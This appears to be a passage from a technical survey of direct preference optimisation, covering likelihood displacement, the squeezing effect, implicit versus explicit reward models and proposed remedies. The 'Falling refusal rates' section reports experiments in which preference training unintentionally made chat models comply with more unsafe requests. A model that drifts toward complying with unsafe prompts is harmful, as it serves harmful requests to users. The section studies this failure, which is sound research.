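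Yang and colleagues also tried clipping, which did much worse than CPO, with a length-controlled win rate of 23.9% against 34.0%. They changed the AI judge between experiments, so it is impossible to tell whether clipping beat DPO. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) instead proposes a loss that penalises the answer the reference model writes when it always picks the most likely next token, but only while the policy still ranks the rejected answer of the pair above the preferred one.

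### Ranking accuracy and win rate

A model can get better at ranking answers while the answers it writes get worse. Chen and colleagues followed a Pythia 2.8B model through DPO training and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with the reference model's on 500 training prompts. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling, so this was not ordinary overfitting.

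A second experiment varied the influence of the reference model by multiplying its lead in the loss by a number from 0 to 2. A multiplier of 1 gives ordinary DPO, while 0 removes the reference model from the loss, and the optimal policy then ranks every pair as the majority does. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction only when the multiplier was 1.25 or more, which kept the policy close to the reference model. Both experiments used one small model and one dataset, so this threshold may differ for other models.

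Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the preferred answers' leads too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pre-training. Ranking accuracy would not reveal this damage, because it depends only on the relative probabilities of two stored answers, while the win rate depends on what the policy writes. A policy can improve its ranking while both stored answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

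## The probability of preferred answers during training

Both answers in a pair can become less likely under DPO because the loss depends on the policy only through the preferred answer's lead. Suppose the reference model gives each answer in a pair a probability of 10%, and $\beta = 1$:

| Policy | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Lead | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
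| Reference model | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0 | 0.693 |
| First trained policy | 50% | 5% | 45% | 2.30 | 0.095 |
| Second trained policy | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 2.30 | 0.095 |

Both trained policies fit the label equally well, but the second almost never gives either answer. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general version of this result in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. The loss stays the same when the probabilities of all the answers in the data for a prompt are multiplied by the same factor, however the remaining probability is spread over other answers.

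In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define *likelihood displacement* as a fall in the average log-probability of preferred answers even though training has reduced the loss. Displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### How large a fall the theory predicts

As the three-answer example showed, even the predicted optimum can make a preferred answer less likely, because an answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z$. If the rewards of the reference model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, this threshold is $1/(2\beta)$ above the mean reward, or 5 standard deviations at $\beta = 0.1$. The better of two sampled answers is, on average, only 0.56 above the mean. The optimum therefore lowers the log-probability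 of the better answer by an average of 44 nats and that of the worse one by 56. Real rewards are unlikely to follow a normal distribution so far from the mean, so the size of these falls is unreliable, but a weak penalty and a few excellent answers are enough to make a preferred answer less likely.

In a later paper than the one that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues gave a different reason to expect a fall, which *MaPPO* (2025) summarises. For any policy,

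$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big) \le 0.$$

Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first. If the model's distribution then exactly matches the distribution of preferred answers, any change to the policy's distribution must lower their average log-probability. *MaPPO* is wrong to call this fall inevitable, because the match is never exact and a policy could raise the probability of the answers in the training set by memorising them. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped this fine-tuning.

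A fall in the preferred answers' log-probability is therefore weak evidence against the theory. The evidence would be stronger if the implicit reward gap grew past the labellers' log-odds, or if probability shifted to answers with lower true reward.

### Implicit rewards without a limit

With one label per pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows towards the infinite gap that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues described, so no finite gap minimises it. At a gap of 5, the model already implies a 99.3% preference, but a larger gap would reduce the loss further. The implicit rewards keep growing until training stops.

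In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) worked out which policies minimise the loss in the limit, assuming that no answer appears in more than one pair and that each answer has its own parameter. These are all the policies that give every rejected answer zero probability and every preferred answer some probability, however small. Such a policy can put nearly all its probability on text that appears nowhere in the data. Fisch and colleagues argue that real training is close to this case, since datasets have few labels per pair and networks have billions of parameters.

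In this setting, $\beta$ affects how fast training moves towards such a policy but not where it ends up. A simple calculation shows how badly this can disrupt the intended role of $\beta$. It uses one pair with one label and applies plain gradient descent directly to the lead until the number of steps times the step size reaches 1,000.

| β | Lead added at the optimum if 80% of labellers agree | Lead added by training on the single label |
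|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 138.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | 21.8 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.9 |

Here the smallest $\beta$ keeps the policy closest to the reference model because $\beta$ also scales the gradient, whereas in theory a smaller $\beta$ always lets the policy move further away. Most developers use optimisers that rescale their steps, so their numbers will differ, but the length of training still matters, and the formula for the optimum does not account for it.

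Fisch and colleagues tracked a small PaLM 2 model during training on Reddit summaries. The probability of both preferred and rejected answers fell while the KL divergence from the reference model rose. Fisch and colleagues conclude that $\beta$ does not effectively control this divergence. But their measurements compare DPO with and without an extra penalty, so the conclusion about $\beta$ rests mainly on the theory. They also tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100 and found that the best one depended on the data, so $\beta$ does have some effect on a training run of limited length.

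### Pairs of similar answers

Fisch and colleagues also studied a model that ignores word order, which shows where the lost probability can go. Suppose the model picks each of four words independently from "the", "cat", "sat", "here" and "there", all equally likely at first, and training prefers "the cat sat here" to "the cat sat there". The three shared words cancel when the sentences' probabilities are compared, so training only raises "here" and lowers "there". The preferred sentence's probability rises from 0.16% to 0.20%, but later falls to 0.007%, by which time "here here here here" has a probability of 57%. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the preferred answer's probability never rises during such training, but the probability itself can still rise briefly, as it does at the start of this example.

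Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024) that displacement, a fall in the probability of preferred answers during training, comes from pairs that differ in few tokens. Razin and colleagues later tested this on UltraFeedback by ranking pairs by *edit distance*, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, adjusted for length. They trained on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The preferred answers gained probability in almost every set, and the few falls were small. Edit distance is therefore a poor predictor of displacement in ordinary chat data, though it may still matter for near-identical answers, such as two solutions to a maths problem that differ by one digit.

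Razin and colleagues found that the model's *hidden representations*, the lists of numbers that the network computes from the text so far, were a better guide. Each token in the vocabulary also has its own list. A token's score as the next token is the inner product of its list and the hidden representation (the sum of the products of matching entries).

They first trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree with it. The table gives the largest falls in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

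| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Among the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" with other capitals or spacing |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |

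The table's largest fall in the probability of a preferred answer is harmless, because the probability moved to other spellings of the same word. In the other three rows, some of the lost probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning, even though those tokens never appeared in the training data.

Preference training can make the preferred answer less probable by raising the score of a third answer even more. In a simple example, each token has two coordinates, one for affirmation and one for how common the word is: "Yes" is (2, 1), "No" is (−2, 1) and "Never" is (−2.5, −1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden representation in the direction of their difference, (0.5, 2). Most of the negative meaning cancels in this difference, so adding it once to the representation raises the score of "No" by 1 and the score of "Yes" by 3. If the probabilities start at 85%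 for "No", 10% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes", adding 1.5 times the difference lowers "No" to 46% and raises "Yes" to 54%. The score of "No" still increases relative to "Never", from 2.1 points ahead to 8.5.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden representations across the preferred and rejected answers. The score is

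$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

They repeated the experiment with sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs chosen by this score. For every model, the probability of preferred answers fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring sets. The score may predict these changes partly because it depends on answer length. Nearly all the inner products between hidden representations are positive, so a longer rejected answer tends to raise the score and a longer preferred answer tends to lower it.

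### Falling refusal rates

Razin and colleagues also showed that displacement can undo safety training. They used DPO to try to make two chat models, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Each model wrote two answers to each unsafe prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. The rates fell similarly on test prompts.

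For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model had picked the better one. These pairs do not compare refusing with complying, so the loss can fall while the model shifts probability from both refusals to a harmful answer. If refusals have the higher true reward, the optimum predicted by the theory would refuse more often. The result therefore departs from the theory, unlike a fall in the probability of preferred answers alone.

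Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO increased the refusal rate when trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Keeping up to 15% also increased it, but the rate fell again when more pairs were kept.

### Pushing down an answer that is already unlikely

Training a model against a rejected answer can also concentrate probability on whatever the model already favours. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the *squeezing effect* and use it to explain why running DPO for too long makes even desired answers less likely.

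The effect follows from how a model converts scores into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers one answer's log-probability also raises every other answer's score in proportion to its current probability. With a step size of 1, pushing down answer D, which has a probability of only 0.1%, has this effect:

| Answer | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | +0.700 | 79.9% |
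| B | 20% | +0.200 | 13.9% |
| C | 9.9% | +0.099 | 6.2% |
| D (rejected) | 0.1% | −0.999 | 0.02% |

D started with almost no probability, so nearly all of the roughly 10 percentage points that A gained came from B and C. If B is the preferred answer, its probability has fallen by almost a third.

DPO pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. If the model chose between whole answers using a single table of freely adjustable scores, the side effects of the two pushes would cancel exactly, and the preferred answer would always become more probable. But real answers consist of many tokens. After the first token where the two answers differ, the model predicts each answer's next token from a different text, so the pushes act on separate distributions and their side effects no longer cancel.

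Kim and colleagues compared one gradient step on a single preference pair with one step on a whole dataset. After the step on a single pair, the preferred answer and an answer similar in meaning became more likely, the rejected answer became less likely, and unrelated answers hardly changed. After the step on the dataset, many preferred answers became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this to interference between related answers, which their theorem about single steps does not account for. Their explanation is plausible, but Razin and colleagues' one-prompt experiments show that longer training can make a preferred answer less likely even without other pairs.

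Later studies try to identify when squeezing is worst. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which examines models that process images and text, finds the effect when the rejected answer is an "easy negative". The loss on such a pair is already small, but DPO's weighting often fails to stop training from lowering the rejected answer's probability further. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to errors that grow quickly in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and proposes a score for finding harmful tokens before each update.

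### Displacement that may be useful

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, argue that displacement can be part of learning to follow instructions. They normalise the ratios $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for all answers into a distribution. If this distribution is more spread out (has higher entropy) than the reference model's, they expect training to move probability away from the reference model's most likely answers. These often include the preferred answers, which therefore become less likely. They expect this when preferences combine many qualities, such as style, helpfulness and safety.

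Their estimates partly support this account. On UltraFeedback, the entropy implied by the preferences was 464 to 696 nats, depending on $\beta$, compared with 375 for the reference model, and preferred answers did lose probability. On Magpie-Pro, the estimates were 694 to 882 nats, compared with 418. But when Won and colleagues measured the same kind of entropy for policies trained with DPO on Magpie-Pro, they got 426, 376, 334 and an unstable 236. If the reference model was the same, only the policy at 426 had higher entropy than the reference model.

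They also built a variant, DPO-PG, that raises the log-probability of preferred answers without raising that of rejected ones. It did better than DPO across eight question-answering benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and reasoning. On WildBench, a test of general instruction-following, it did worse than every DPO run. The results on Arena-Hard, a similar test, were less consistent:

| Training data | DPO win rate, four values of β | DPO-PG win rate |
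|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Pro | 18.5% to 23.4% | 19.6% |
| Magpie-G27 | 25.4% to 30.0% | 24.0% |

So preventing displacement probably hurts performance in open-ended conversation and helps where questions have one right answer. Entropy explains this difference less convincingly, because on Magpie-G27 the DPO policy with by far the highest entropy scored lowest of the four on both conversation tests.

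The squeezing effect also seems to predict the opposite change, with probability concentrating on the most likely answers instead of spreading out. Won and colleagues' figures do not show which change occurs, because they are for the entropy of the ratios, not of the policy. Both changes could occur if training concentrates probability when the model chooses some tokens and spreads it out when the model chooses others.

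### Remedies and the predicted optimum

Fisch and colleagues' remedy, *reward-model distillation*, comes closest to restoring the theory. It first fits an explicit reward model $r$, then trains the policy so that its implicit reward gaps match the reward model's, by minimising

$$\Big(\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]-\big[\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2.$$

The target gap is finite, so $\beta$ again determines how far the lead should move. Fisch and colleagues prove that the minimiser is the RLHF optimum for that reward, provided the pairs cover every possible answer. With an ordinary dataset, probability can still shift to answers outside it. The target gaps are also only as accurate as the reward model, which may have been trained on the same single labels.

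One test of distillation used pairs of summaries labelled by an "oracle" reward model. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, and the share in which the longer summary won varied between sets, from 20% to 80%. Distilled policies earned more oracle reward than DPO or IPO when that share was half or less. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, a version of distillation that used several reward models beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. These experiments show that distillation is more robust to biased data, but they do not measure how close the policies came to the predicted optimum.

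Fisch and colleagues also added a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ to DPO, which discourages the policy from giving low probability to answers that are likely under the reference model. This reduced the fall in the probability of both preferred and rejected answers, but did not achieve a higher oracle reward than distillation. In their simplified analysis, the penalty makes the gap finite, but the size of the gap depends on the strength of the penalty, not on the labellers' preferences. A penalty strength that implies an 80% preference for one pair therefore implies it for every pair, including those on which labellers were unanimous.

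Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, replace the KL penalty instead. They show that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes only to the answers in the data. If some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in the data, the optimum of that objective reduces the probability of every answer in the data to at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference value. Their method, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that raises this limit to 100%, so the probabilities can still fall but don't have to. With $t = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the implicit reward changes from $\beta\log t$ to $\beta(\log t)/t$.

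They trained Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries with $\beta = 0.01$. Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first epoch (one pass through the data) kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred answers still became less likely on average under SquaredPO, but by much less than under DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's summaries to those of the reference model.

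| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but hardly improved on the reference model. Its penalty is much stronger than DPO's at the same $\beta$. If the preferred answer's probability doesn't change, reaching an implicit reward gap of 4.6 requires making the rejected answer $e^{460}$ times less likely under DPO, but only 100 times less likely under SquaredPO. A comparison with DPO at a larger $\beta$ would show how much of the benefit comes from the shape of the penalty rather than its strength. SquaredPO does not restore the original prediction, since it aims at a different optimum, and with single labels its loss still has no finite minimum.

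A more direct approach is to reward high probability for preferred answers, as Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive and several other methods do. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding a supervised fine-tuning term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusals further. Filtering helps because more of the remaining pairs compare refusal with compliance. Neither remedy makes the gap finite, and the extra term may even move the policy further from the predicted optimum, which gives many preferred answers a lower probability.

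Other remedies weaken or redirect the push on rejected answers:

- *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adjusts it according to the current probabilities of the two answers.
- *MaPPO* softens it using prior knowledge, which could bring the gap closer to the labellers' log-odds if that knowledge is accurate.
- Sharpness-aware minimisation, the method in the study of curvature, steers training away from sharply curved regions of the loss.
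- *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) looks for small changes to the model that make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

These methods may well prevent damage during training, but higher probabilities for preferred answers would not show that a policy had reached the predicted optimum.

Better data can also raise win rates, but these measure the quality of a model's answers and do not show whether the preferred answers kept their probability during training. Kim and colleagues replaced the preferred answers in UltraFeedback with the best of several samples from the model being trained, as scored by a reward model. The resulting policy beat ordinary DPO 52.7% of the time, and a second round raised this to 58.6%.

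## The tuned model as a reward model

DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely while widening the gap in implicit reward between them. A tuned model that rarely writes the preferred answer may therefore still be able to identify it as the better one. The DPO paper's subtitle, which calls the language model a reward model, suggests using a tuned model to score answers it never saw in training.

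Every policy has an implicit reward, as the derivation showed, but that reward may not rank new answers as people would. Researchers test this by measuring the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs and comparing it with that of an explicit reward model.

An explicit reward model usually starts from the same kind of language model and minimises the same Bradley-Terry loss, but it computes the score differently. Let $h(x,y)$ be the network's hidden representation after it has read the prompt and the whole answer. The explicit reward is the inner product of this representation with a learned list of weights $u$. The implicit reward adds up log-ratios over the answer's tokens:

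$$r_{\mathrm{explicit}}(x,y) = \langle u, h(x,y)\rangle, \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

If both forms could represent the true reward, and the pairs had enough labels and coverage, both would recover the same reward gaps. A clear difference in accuracy on new pairs means at least one of these conditions failed.

Using the implicit reward also requires the right reference model. *RewardBench* (2024) reports that DPO models perform clearly worse as reward models without one, and that substituting a similar base model reduced accuracy to about chance. Some developers do not document which reference model they used, so published scores for their models may be too low.

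### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of reward on three datasets: UltraFeedback, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, and conversations from Chatbot Arena. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets. The table shows their accuracies, in per cent, averaged over the three training datasets.

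| Base model | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 73.4 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 | 77.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |

The implicit and explicit rewards perform about equally on familiar data. On the other datasets, the explicit reward has the higher average for every combination of base model and training data. Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward trailed by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

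The other datasets differ from the training data in both prompts and answers, so the researchers also tested each change separately, using Gemma 2B. To change only the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change only the answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 then judged. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one in both tests.

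Gemma 2B was an exception after training on Chatbot Arena. Its implicit reward was about 1 point better on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset, and scored 60.1% against 56.3% on RewardBench. After training on UltraFeedback, it did worse on RewardBench, with 63.8% against 69.4%.

DPO and the explicit reward model were also trained with different settings, which could explain some of the gap on unfamiliar data. The researchers chose the settings for each by its accuracy on familiar data. As a result, DPO made two passes through the data at a low learning rate, and the explicit model made one pass at a higher rate.

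### The same data, loss and starting models

Razin, Lin and colleagues removed these differences in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). They trained both kinds of reward three times from each of six Gemma, Qwen and Llama chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same pairs, loss, learning rate and number of passes. Both kinds ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly, so any difference on new pairs comes from how the rewards generalise.

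The main experiment used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback as training data. The researchers tested the rewards on new UltraFeedback pairs, on GPT-4.1's paraphrases and translations of those pairs, and on maths and code. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Test pairs | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 57.9 | 68.7 |
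| UltraFeedback, in French | 61.6 | 64.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Maths, from RewardBench | 73.7 | 51.3 |
| Maths, from RewardMATH | 59.3 | 59.4 |
| Code, from RewardBench | 83.0 | 75.4 |

The explicit reward was better when the subject stayed the same, even when the wording or language changed. When the subject changed to maths or code, the implicit reward was equal or better, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

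Each test set has only 200 pairs, and every model is tested on the same ones, so repeating the training does not remove the element of chance in which pairs were chosen. A gap of 3 points, as in French, could easily disappear with a different 200 pairs. The 11-point gap on paraphrases is much harder to attribute to chance, and the explicit reward did better there in all 18 matched comparisons.

The implicit reward also lost by more than 10 points on new UltraFeedback pairs in their original wording, but Lin and colleagues found gaps of less than 3 points on this dataset. They trained on far more data, so the most likely explanation is that implicit rewards need more pairs to reach the same accuracy.

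A second experiment trained the rewards on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH. Both reached 97% accuracy on new pairs from the same source, but on RewardBench's maths pairs the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit one 51.5%. This is the largest gap in the study and the hardest to interpret. The explicit reward did better on RewardBench than on RewardMATH, so the correct answers in the two benchmarks may share a stylistic feature that it learned. The implicit reward was much more accurate on RewardBench's maths pairs after training on chat than after training on maths.

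On chat data, both maths-trained rewards scored below 50%, so comparing them is not very informative. On code, the implicit reward again scored higher, at 74.0% against 60.4% for the other.

### Why particular words matter

To explain these results, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a pair changes the reward of some other answer. They simplified the problem by holding the hidden representations fixed, so that training changes only the final layer. For an explicit reward, the change in the score of a new answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ is proportional to

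$$\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\; h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big\rangle.$$

The wording of a new answer affects its score only through how the network represents it. If the network represents "certainly" much as it represents "yes", then training on a preference for "yes" over "no" also raises the score of "certainly".

For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over every combination of a token $a$ in the new answer and a token $b$ in a training answer. Each term is the similarity of the two contexts multiplied by a coefficient. The terms for the preferred answer count positively and those for the rejected answer negatively. If $p$ and $q$ are the model's next-token distributions at the positions of $a$ and $b$, the coefficient is

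$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v),$$

where the first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose that at both positions the model gives "yes" 50%, "certainly" 30% and "no" 20%. Training that raises "yes" then has a coefficient of +0.38 for "yes" itself and −0.42 for "certainly". The two words compete for the same place in the sentence, so a higher probability for one means a lower probability for the other, although they mean the same thing.

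Razin and colleagues prove that when answers are one token long, the implicit reward gap between two tokens that never appear in the training pairs stays at zero, so accuracy on such tokens stays at 50%. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs can rank these tokens correctly if their hidden representations are arranged by meaning.

The researchers tested the idea on full networks with statements that the model had to agree or disagree with. In training, the preferred answers ended in "yes" or "sure" and the rejected ones in "no" or "never". Both kinds of reward ranked these answers perfectly, even for new statements. The researchers then changed the preferred endings to "certainly" or "absolutely" and the rejected ones to "nope" or "not really". The explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly.

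An accuracy of 2% means that training systematically pushed the new answers in the wrong direction, which the coefficients allow when answers have several tokens. The exact figure probably depends partly on the wording chosen. The reworded preferred answers all begin with "My", as do half of the rejected answers in training, so a model that had learned to avoid "My" would make the same mistakes. Such a model would still be relying on particular tokens, but different paraphrases might give a much less extreme result.

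Using Llama 3.1 8B, Razin and colleagues also tested whether two other differences between the rewards explain the explicit reward's advantage on reworded answers. Explicit rewards use the representation of the complete answer, while implicit rewards also depend on representations of unfinished text, and only implicit rewards use a reference model. The advantage remained when the explicit reward used the average of the representations at every token of the answer, and when the implicit reward was trained without a reference model.

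A third way to compute a reward is to show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. This reward also comes from next-token probabilities, but always for the same word. It scored 66.6% on the reworded and translated pairs, almost the same as the ordinary explicit reward. This further suggests that the weakness lies in scoring an answer by the probabilities of its own words.

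### Judging without generating

Another explanation for weak implicit rewards is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. On this account, an explicit reward model only has to check answers, whereas a model that provides an implicit reward must also learn to write good ones. The abstract of *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* gives this explanation and adds that DPO's objective needs a larger model to fit well.

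A model can rank answers correctly and still rarely generate a correct one. Suppose the reference model produces a correct answer once in a million attempts. If the policy doubles the probability of every correct answer relative to every wrong one, its implicit reward ranks all such pairs correctly, but the policy still succeeds only about once in 500,000 attempts. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that an implicit reward can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

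They demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. A proposed route is easy to check, but no known method finds a valid one quickly in every large network. The researchers trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 networks of 10 points, each with one valid route as the preferred answer and one invalid route as the rejected answer. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit reward 0.980. The model with the implicit reward never produced a valid route when asked to write one, for either the training or the test networks.

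The difference in accuracy is two or three networks, so it does not show that implicit rewards are better at this task. The model also made only one attempt per network in each run, so a success rate of one in several thousand could have gone unnoticed. Neither point affects the main result, since the implicit reward was almost perfect at recognising answers that the model could hardly ever write.

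The experiment seriously weakens the claim that an implicit reward judges badly because the model must learn to generate. Difficult generation could still hurt implicit rewards on ordinary text, where answers are not simply right or wrong. The experiment also leaves open whether the difference in difficulty between checking an answer and writing one explains the advantage of online training, which concerns the policies' answers.

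*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* removes the step that turns the network's raw token scores into log-probabilities, and its abstract reports a more effective implicit reward. This remedy may work for a different reason from the one the abstract gives. Without that step, and with fixed representations, only the term for identical tokens remains in the coefficient $\rho$, so training on "yes" would no longer lower the reward of "certainly", although it would not raise it either. However, a sum of raw scores is not a log-probability, so the formula for the predicted optimum no longer connects the reward to the policy.

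### Where implicit rewards do better

*RM-Bench* (2024) reports that implicit rewards are more accurate than explicit ones on a benchmark of subtle errors, in which the correct and incorrect answers also vary in length and formatting. It compares models from the Tülu 2.5 series, with one explicit and one implicit reward trained on each of four datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 50%.

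| Training data | Explicit | Implicit | DPO model without its reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The implicit reward outperforms the explicit reward on all four datasets, by 2 to 5 points, though none of these rewards performs well. *RM-Bench* attributes the advantage to the reference model, because accuracy drops sharply without it. But DPO trains the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's, so removing the reference model leaves a raw probability that was not trained as a reward. The drop confirms that the implicit reward needs the reference model, but it doesn't explain why the implicit reward does better than the explicit one.

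These results are more consistent with the pattern Razin and colleagues found than with a general ranking of the two methods. The benchmark includes maths and code, which differ from most of the training data. A subtle error in either may change only a few tokens, so sensitivity to individual tokens could be an advantage.

### Training on a model's own rewards

A developer can also use the implicit reward to label new training data without further help from people or other models. Chen, Liu and colleagues did this in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), starting with two models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. For each prompt, the current model wrote 16 answers. The answer with the highest implicit reward became the preferred one in a new pair, and the answer with the lowest became the rejected one. The researchers then ran DPO again, with the current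 model as the new reference, and repeated the process once.

The implicit reward strongly favoured long answers. In the first round of new pairs, the preferred answer was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for each character, chosen so that preferred and rejected answers had almost the same average length. They also mixed in some of the original UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

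| Method | Zephyr 7B, round 1 | Zephyr 7B, round 2 | Llama 3 8B, round 1 | Llama 3 8B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More DPO on the original pairs | 13.4 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| The model judges its answers when prompted | 15.4 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| Implicit reward with length penalty | 19.0 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

The starting models scored 12.7% and 18.2%, so the gains are substantial. But most of Zephyr's gain depended on the length penalty, which is not part of the theory. With only newly labelled pairs, one round raised the win rate to 13.3% without the penalty and to 18.9% with it. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds.

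In theory, a model that labels its own answers learns nothing new about preferences. Let $\pi_0$ be the tuned policy, and use its implicit reward for another round with the same $\beta$ and with $\pi_0$ as the reference. The predicted optimum is then

$$\pi_1 \;\propto\; \pi_0\,e^{\hat r/\beta} \;=\; \frac{\pi_0^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}},$$

which is exactly the mixture of models that Liu and colleagues used to imitate training with half the penalty. In the three-answer example, it raises the best answer from 53% to 80%. A further round corresponds to a third of the original $\beta$. Chen and colleagues' labels always favour the higher-scoring answer, so their procedure does not follow this formula exactly. Even so, part of their gain may come from a weaker penalty. They themselves suspect that much of it comes from training on the model's own recent answers.

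GPT-4o also judged 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers as a direct test of the labels. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained from the same starting model on the same data, and 65.6% for an explicit model trained on 555,000 pairs. However, these pairs came from the new training set, which consists of the answers that the length-adjusted implicit reward had ranked first and last out of 16. This selection favours the implicit reward, because it picks pairs that the implicit reward scores unusually far apart but the explicit models may not. Pairs drawn at random from Zephyr's answers would give a fairer comparison.

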